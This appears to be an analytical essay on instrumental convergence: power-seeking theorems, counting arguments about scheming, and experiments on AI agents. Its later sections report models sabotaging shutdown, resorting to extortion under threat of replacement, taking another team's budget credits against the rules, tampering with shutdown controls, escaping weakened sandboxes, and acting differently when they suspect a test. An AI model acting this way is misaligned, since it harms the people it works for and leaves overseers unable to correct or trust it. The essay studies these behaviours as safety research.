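The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related problem in an online discussion with Turner. He thought it was misguided to study optimal policies at all. The best possible brain for human reproduction would probably contain vast knowledge from birth, but this doesn't help predict what people actually do.

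Turner replied that the optimal case was a simplified first step, and that some predictions also hold for agents that aren't optimal. A beginner can't predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov will open a game, but can be sure that he won't lose in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that staying switched on serves most goals better, a highly intelligent agent can see it too.

Ngo then distinguished the reward that shapes a system during training from the goals it pursues afterwards. Instrumental convergence is about the goals, and the space of goals that agents might learn could be very different from the space of reward functions. For example, it might be easy for neural networks to learn rules about how to act but very hard for them to learn to plan for outcomes. In that case, training on almost any reward function would produce agents that score well without developing convergent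 instrumental goals. Turner agreed that this was important, and said the lesson of the theorems applies only to systems whose goals match their reward.

Turner later added a note to the discussion, telling Ngo that not listening about optimal policies had been a serious error that hurt the work. Turner still thought the theorems were informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function defined over their own representation of the world.

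This retraction is about optimal policies, not the space of goals. It makes Ngo's other objection more pressing, because if the theorems are about internal utility functions, we need to know which ones training tends to produce.

In 2024, Turner went further, calling the two main papers on power-seeking irrelevant counting arguments. Turner regretted spending thousands of hours on such theorems and blamed the belief that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximise reward. In modern methods, reward mainly controls how strongly the training algorithm reinforces what the system has just done.

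Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that AI systems could still be dangerous, because many of the goals they learn would give them reason to seek power. They add that training could strengthen such goals. A system that expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour will behave well while they are watching and earn high reward, which reinforces whatever goals led it to behave well.

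### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training in the theorems. They assume that an agent learns a goal equivalent to a reward function, which may differ from the one its designers used. The agent's "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which its behaviour in training was optimal.

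CoinRun is a video game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent that received correct feedback throughout training competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation.

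The theorem concerns an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or do something else, and from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. Training never tested the rewards its goal assigns to the states it can now reach. Krakovna and Kramar argue that swapping those rewards among the new states therefore gives another goal that fits training equally well.

Suppose shutting down is optimal under some goal in the set. In the model, the agent gets the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other places repeatedly. Suppose also that the agent is patient enough for its discounted visits to one of these places to add up to more than one. If shutting down is still the better choice, its reward must be higher than the reward for that place. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent can collect the higher one repeatedly by staying on, so shutting down is no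 longer optimal.

If there are *n* such places, there are *n* of these swaps. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetable procedures then implies that goals in the set that favour staying on outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least *n* to one. If training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set, as Krakovna and Kramar assume, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least *n*/(*n* + 1). More patient agents are more likely to avoid it, because more places meet the condition on visits.

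Giving the reward for shutdown only once makes shutting down the best choice much less often. Suppose the alternative is to stay in a single room, γ is 0.9, and both rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The room's reward then counts ten times, so shutting down is best only 5% of the time. If the agent kept getting the reward for being off, shutting down would be best 50% of the time. This second model suits some goals better. For example, if a robot's goal is a quiet house, the house stays quiet after the robot switches itself off.

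Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and call for work on how likely these assumptions are to hold. Besides the random choice of goal, they assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, that the agent is patient, and that the new situation is very different from training.

### What training leaves open

Suppose a delivery robot trains in a warehouse, where it can stop at a loading bay or in a storeroom, and it always chooses the loading bay. Its owner then moves it to an office building, where it can switch itself off in a cupboard or settle in one of three rooms. It can't return to the warehouse. To keep the numbers simple, assume that the robot is very patient and that, if it switches itself off, it keeps getting the reward for being off.

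If a goal assigns the rewards 0 through 5 to the six places in some order, there are 720 possible goals. Training rules out the 360 that rank the storeroom above the loading bay. Of the remaining 360, 90 rank being off above all three rooms. That is a quarter, the same share as before training. So watching the robot in the warehouse doesn't help its owner predict what it will do in the office building.

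This depends on the office building having been out of reach during training, a condition that Krakovna and Kramar's list doesn't include. Suppose instead that a door to the building was open throughout training, γ is 0.9, and the robot stayed in the loading bay for a reward of 1 at every step, worth 10 in total. A goal with a single reward of 5 for switching off fits this behaviour, because 5 is less than 10. If we swap that reward with the reward for one of the rooms, the robot could have had 5 at every step by walking through the door. It would have left the loading bay, so the swapped goal doesn't fit its behaviour in training. This problem doesn't arise in CoinRun, because an agent can't walk from one level into a version of it with the coin elsewhere.

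The example also assumes that the robot has a separate reward for every place. It might instead have learned to value some feature that places share. Suppose the loading bay is brightly lit and has a green sign, while the storeroom is dim and has a red one. Liking green signs and liking bright light both fit the training. In the office building, the cupboard is dim and has a green sign, while the rooms are bright and have red signs.

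| What the robot learned to value | Chance that it switches off, with 3 rooms | With 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Each place separately, at random | 25% | 1% |
| Green signs | 100% | 100% |
| Bright light | 0% | 0% |
| Green signs with probability 70%, bright light with probability 30% | 70% | 70% |

The number of rooms matters only in the first row. In the last row, we need to know how likely training is to produce each of the two goals, and counting rooms doesn't help with that.

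The CoinRun agent went to the end of the level, as it had throughout training. This mistake looks more like a confusion between two features than a random assignment of rewards to new states. CoinRun is therefore good evidence that training can leave a goal undetermined, but it doesn't support the assumption that every goal compatible with training is equally likely.

### Can we count the goals that training leaves open?

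Krakovna and Kramar's assumption about random choice resembles what AI researchers call a counting argument. The best-known example is about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the argument in the report *Scheming AIs*, a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. There are "more" schemers in this sense, so we should expect training to produce one, other things being equal. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which we should give scheming substantial weight unless we have some reason to think that training avoids it.

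Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They describe a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with four-digit numbers. The number of functions that give the right answers to those 992 problems has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions get most other sums wrong. If training picked one of them at random, the network would fail on new problems, but it does learn to add.

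Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent the bad functions by deliberately training some to do well on their training data and badly on everything else. Ordinary training could have found these networks, which are often close to the ones it does find, so limits on what networks can represent don't explain why it doesn't.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different results depending on how we divide up the possibilities. A die lands on each face equally often because people make dice that way, and it almost never comes to rest on a corner, although that is also a possible position.

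They also doubt that an AI system will have a separate "goal slot" that training fills with one goal or another. They think a system learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and that describing its goals is a way of summarising its behaviour. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that we should count the settings of a network's parameters, not the functions it could compute. Suppose a network has 20 bits of memory. A general rule that fits the training data takes up 8 bits, and the other 12 make no difference, so 4,096 settings produce the same function. Memorising the answers takes 15 bits, and the other 5 determine what the network does with new problems, so 32 settings produce 32 different functions. Most of the functions therefore memorise, but most of the settings generalise,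 so if we count settings, we should expect the network to generalise.

This is a good defence of counting in general, but it makes the argument for scheming harder to complete. Someone would have to estimate how many parameter settings produce schemers and how many produce systems with the goals their designers intended. Turner points out that anyone who could do this for future systems could probably also make fundamental contributions to the theory of deep learning.

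Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope with a different example. A man went out to eat in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should think he probably ate Chinese food. Learning that he recently played golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, should hardly change our view of what he ate. Similarly, the fact that networks generalise counts against scheming only if whatever makes them generalise also makes them unlikely to scheme.

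Belrose and Pope do offer such a reason. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith doesn't examine this reason in detail, but agrees that good evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh a counting argument. Carlsmith questions the simpler suggestion that training favours systems which behave alike in training and afterwards, on the grounds that a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Experiments on what networks tend to learn could help settle this part of the dispute. The addition example refutes the simple count of functions, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1%.

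### Goals that training cannot tell apart

In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that counting goals and comparing their simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. The instruction "the goal is helpfulness" is longer than "the goal is", which leaves the rest to whatever happens to be in memory. The shorter instruction covers a great many goals, nearly all of them bad.

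Byrnes also argues that training can't rule those goals out if the system understands its situation. Whatever its goal, its best strategy is to give the right answers until training ends. Its behavior in training is then consistent with every goal, including goals unrelated to the task.

Another participant objected that counting adds nothing once we weight the possibilities. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that it is close to 60%. The participant also pointed out that moving the coin in a couple of percent of CoinRun's training levels was enough to fix the agent's mistake. A huge number of strange goals would also have fitted the new levels, but the agent learned to go for the coin.

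The CoinRun agents had no information about being in training, so the result doesn't address Byrnes's argument. Byrnes acknowledges this difference, and accepts that counting arguments would be negligible evidence if we had other reasons to rule out scheming by systems that understand their situation. He also accepts that deception takes extra computation, because the system must track both the truth and its false story, though he thinks this may matter very little.

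The same disagreement limits what we can conclude from broad training. Thorstad expects goals to misgeneralise less as systems learn from a wider range of situations. An agent trained on a simple game about opening chests with keys may end up hoarding the keys, but any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. More varied training leaves fewer situations in which an honest system's behaviour is untested, but it doesn't distinguish an honest system from a schemer, which would pass the same tests and could explain the mistake equally well.

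Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods would give more powerful AI systems preferences very different from ours, partly because there are many ways to perform well in training. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* criticizes them for offering no theory that data could test. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay remarks that there are also many ways to perform well in training on the tasks where deep learning succeeds. For example, language models trained to follow instructions using English examples also follow instructions in other languages.

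### What makes a goal random?

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the question to Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The puzzle has no answer until we specify how to choose the chord. If we choose the two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, it is 1/4.

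"Random goal" is ambiguous in the same way. We could randomly pick a reward for every state, a short description of a goal, or the parameters of a network, and each method would give different odds. Krakovna and Kramar specify a method, but choose it for simplicity, not because training works that way.

A more realistic method would make the predictions better but less general. Tarsney notes that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals can give only limited support to convergence in Bostrom's sense, which is supposed to hold for a wide range of goals. This loss of generality may be acceptable to someone who wants to predict what a particular system will do.

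One reader of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* replied that the choice of method hardly matters. The reader argued that some of the possible parameter settings of an enormous network would produce a superintelligent system, but only a tiny fraction of those systems would be friendly. To make friendly systems likely, we would have to build a lot of specific information into how we draw the parameters.

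The essay's author answered with an example from biology. Of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Most would produce something more like a blob of brain. Yet animals as clever as mice commonly have legs, because evolution doesn't draw DNA at random. The author accepts that counting possibilities provides some evidence, but gives it less weight the further the counting is from how developers train systems. Training also puts a lot of specific information into a network's parameters. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to design training that makes friendliness as common among AI systems as legs are among animals as clever as mice.

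## What have experiments that vary an agent's goal found?

Even without a complete theory of training, researchers can test whether agents with different goals seek the same things. They can give agents different goals, offer them something that looks useful, and count how many take it.

### What would a fair test look like?

An experimenter who wants to know whether an AI system tends to acquire computing credits needs to test it on tasks with many different goals, because convergence is a claim about many goals and a high rate on one task might only reflect something about that task. She should offer the same credits in every task. If the resource varied too, she couldn't tell whether the goal or the resource made the difference. She also needs some tasks where credits are useless. If the system takes them in 60% of the tasks where they help and 55% of the tasks where they don't, their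 usefulness accounts for only five percentage points. The rest might be habit, or the system might be guessing that she left the credits there for it to take.

Useless things can attract an agent too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model moving around gridworlds, simple environments made of square cells. In one gridworld, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. Another gridworld had no door, so the key was useless, but the key still systematically influenced what the agent did. Without the second gridworld, all of the agent's interest in keys would have looked like good planning.

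### Maps of POWER

The goals of simulated agents are easy to vary, because a goal can be just a list of random numbers. In 2022, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo used random goals to map POWER, which measures how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over reward functions. They gave each cell of a grid an independent random reward between 0 and 1, computed the best policy for each set of rewards, and averaged the results across sets for each starting cell.

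On a three-by-three grid where the agent can stay or move one cell up, down, left or right, the centre has the most POWER. For an agent that cares only about its next step, POWER is 3/4 in a corner, where it has three cells to choose from, 4/5 in the middle of a side and 5/6 in the centre. In a larger maze, a short-sighted agent with γ = 0.01 had the least POWER at dead ends and the most at junctions, which all had about the same POWER. For a far-sighted agent with γ = 0.99, POWER was highest in a few central cells. A junction near the edge offered as many immediate moves as a central one, but it was at least ten steps from the far corner, while every cell was within seven steps of the central junction.

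Harris and Suo then added a second agent. One agent represented a powerful AI and the other a human, who learns so much more slowly that the human's behavior hardly changes while the AI learns. Averaging over pairs of reward functions, they found that agents whose final goals didn't compete still tended to compete over states that were useful for achieving those goals. They called this direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence.

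A strength of these studies is that they test many goals in a fixed environment. But the single-agent maps only calculate what the definition of POWER implies for a particular grid, so they could not have provided evidence against that definition. The result about competition was less predictable, though it still depends on optimal agents and random rewards. The maps also don't show where agents end up. A very patient agent goes to the cell with the highest reward and stays there. On the three-by-three grid, that cell is the centre one time in nine, as often as it is any particular corner.

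### Random goals as a measure of ability

Turner put random goals to a practical use. A factory robot with a badly specified goal might break expensive equipment, and correcting the goal afterwards won't repair it. Designers can't list every kind of damage in advance. Turner's penalty for changing an agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals, a method called attainable utility preservation, doesn't require such a list. For an action *a* in state *s*, the robot gets

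R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here R is the reward for the robot's task, *n* is the number of auxiliary goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total discounted reward the robot could get for auxiliary goal *i* if it started in state *s* with action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing.

Suppose the robot could score 6, 4 and 8 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing now, but only 5, 1 and 8 if it took a shortcut through some tins of paint. The changes are 1, 3 and 0, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 4/3. If the shortcut is worth one extra unit of task reward, which is less than the penalty, the robot goes round the paint. The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages the robot from gaining power it doesn't need.

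Turner tested the method in small gridworlds and then in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live and die by fixed rules. Random auxiliary goals made the agents cautious while still letting them do their tasks well. This is indirect evidence that very different goals depend on some of the same things, since otherwise protecting the ability to pursue random goals would do little to prevent damage that matters to people. It isn't evidence about what agents pursue, because these agents never pursued the auxiliary goals and the penalty gave them a reason not to seek power.

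### Written tests of language models

An experimenter can change a language model's task with one sentence, but the model keeps any preferences it acquired in training. An experiment with a hundred tasks may therefore test far fewer than a hundred different goals.

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests a model on 76 written tasks. The tasks cover six behaviours: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deceiving. A second model judges whether each answer shows reasoning towards such behaviour.

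Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave all 76 tasks to 16 versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think, each from a different point in its training. After the model learned from example answers, 25% of its responses showed instrumental reasoning. This rose to 38% after training on preferences between answers, and to 46% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. By the end of that stage it had fallen to 12%. Compared with the first version, the last one had stopped giving such answers on 13 tasks and started on three. In preliminary tests of a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 36% to 22% between the same two stages.

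The peak is less certain than the final decline. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model judge the same answers, and at the peak the two judges agreed on only 55% of them. When one judge flags 46% of answers, a second judge labelling at random would agree with it about half the time. Agreement was 88% for the final version, although some of that agreement would be expected by chance because nearly every answer got the same label.

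The results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily makes models more prone to instrumental reasoning. They are weaker evidence about convergence, because Alparslan and colleagues compare stages of training rather than goals. The results also come from written answers about avoiding shutdown, not from attempts to avoid it.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) varies the instructions instead. One short addition to the prompt tells a model to put finishing its objective first and preserve its ability to act. Another tells it to be transparent and accept being overridden, and forbids behavior such as deception and resisting shutdown. The study compares how often the model shows instrumental-convergence tendencies under each prompt, and the difference measures how easily a prompt can steer it. However, a model that preserves its ability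 to act when told to may only be following instructions.

### Shutdown and the threat of replacement

Other experiments let models act. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research reported that models working on simple maths tasks sabotaged their own shutdown at high rates. In response, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda asked whether the cause was self-preservation or ambiguous instructions. Reviewing this work in *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko conclude that ambiguity and sensitivity to prompt wording can explain much of the behaviour.

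A model that is instructed to finish a set of maths problems and then told it is about to be shut down has to infer which matters more to the user. It might block the shutdown because it treats getting the answers as the user's priority. Clearer instructions should prevent sabotage that happens for this reason, but they might not stop a model that avoids shutdown in order to achieve some other goal. The maths tasks also cover only one kind of assigned goal, so even unambiguous sabotage would not show that the tendency holds across goals.

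Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" experiments, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), put models in fictional companies where they faced threats of replacement. Some resorted to extortion or leaked information. Self-preservation is on Bostrom's list of convergent goals, so a threat of replacement is a relevant test, but a dramatic fictional scenario may prompt a model to act out a familiar story. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that the models' behaviour depended on whether the experimenters led them to think they were being tested. They also cite a 2026 study by Mia Hopman and colleagues, who used more realistic scenarios about self-preservation, resources and protecting goals. Misbehaviour was rare, but it was very sensitive to short passages in the prompt that encouraged the model to act independently.

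### Useful and useless shortcuts

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a fair test, because it includes a condition in which the tempting shortcut is useless. They gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, an agent trying to prevent a budget shortfall could cut its team's use of cloud services and request an extension, or it could take credits from another team. An agent trying to finish an analysis could tamper with the controls that were about to shut down its machine. Each task had eight versions, and each model did every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

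The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table gives the results for six of the eight versions, with 210 runs of each.

| Version | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official procedure works | 4 (1.9%) |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 (1.9%) |
| The same as the first, but with vague rules | 14 (6.7%) |
| Rules allow the shortcut, and it is useful | 17 (8.1%) |
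| Rules allow the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official procedure doesn't work | 37 (17.6%) |

The fourth and fifth rows differ only in whether the shortcut helps with the task. Models took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, so in this experiment usefulness mattered, and habit or curiosity explains little. The models' own accounts support this, since an audit found that in 78 of the 86 cases the model had explicitly connected the shortcut with its task.

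Even so, models rarely took a useful shortcut that the rules allowed. They seldom needed it, because they completed almost 99% of the tasks when the official procedure worked. The shortcut could make success on those tasks easier but not much more likely, which may also explain why telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the official procedure failed, the shortcut became much more valuable, and models took it more often than in any other version, though most still didn't. In one run where the procedure failed, GPT-5.5 reported a shortfall of 500 credits that it had no authority to cover, and left the task unfinished. Facing the same shortfall, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later.

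The experiment doesn't meet the other requirement, which is to offer the same resource for many goals. The shortcut involved credits in the budget task and maintenance controls in another, so the goal and the shortcut changed together. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, and we can't tell whether their goals or their shortcuts were responsible. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that evidence that something is useful within a task does not establish convergence across final goals. A more direct test would offer the same spare credits in all seven tasks, including some where money doesn't help.

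### The same temptation, different models

All ten models faced the same tasks and shortcuts. Two Gemini models took the shortcut in 57 of 336 runs (17%), and the other eight models took it in 29 of 1,344 (about 2%). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. In a follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave the Gemini models three of the tasks again, with the official procedure blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only four of 18 when the prompt reminded them to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules.

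Tests of whether agents stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, show similar differences. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help. Recent Claude models used the way out about 20% to 33% of the time, but they then misbehaved much less often than their predecessors. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, can reduce how often models reach outside by as much as 96%. Telling a model the rules doesn't make what's outside any less useful for the task, so the change must come from how the model weighs that usefulness against other things.

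In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, while the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

Such credentials could be useful for many goals even though the difference is this large. They may have been just as useful to Mythos 5.2, which left them alone because it gave more weight to staying within its limits. Or it may have been better at finishing the tasks without help, which would have made them less useful to it. But the difference is a problem for predicting behaviour from usefulness alone. If agents tended to pursue whatever is useful for most goals, regardless of their training, we would not expect one model to pursue it about 13 times as often as another from the same developer. The low figure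 also doesn't show that the tendency has gone, because training may have taught the model to respect sandboxes without making it less inclined to seek other kinds of advantage.

Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved well because it suspected a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs of this and found only 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic also looks for suspicion in a model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that a judge model reviewed transcripts from one audit of Mythos 5.2 and, in 43% of them, found signs that awareness of being tested had affected one of Mythos 5.2's choices. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction,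 this awareness changes behaviour.

As a rough calculation, suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and never used anything from outside in those. Its violation rate in the other 57% would then be 5.4%, still far below Mythos 5's 39%. To hide a rate that high, suspicion would have to prevent violations in about 92% of scenarios. The audit figure can't rule this out, because it comes from different tests, and a deliberately weakened sandbox may look more suspicious than the situations in the audit. Suspicion could also increase violations, if the model treats rule-breaking in a fake environment as harmless.
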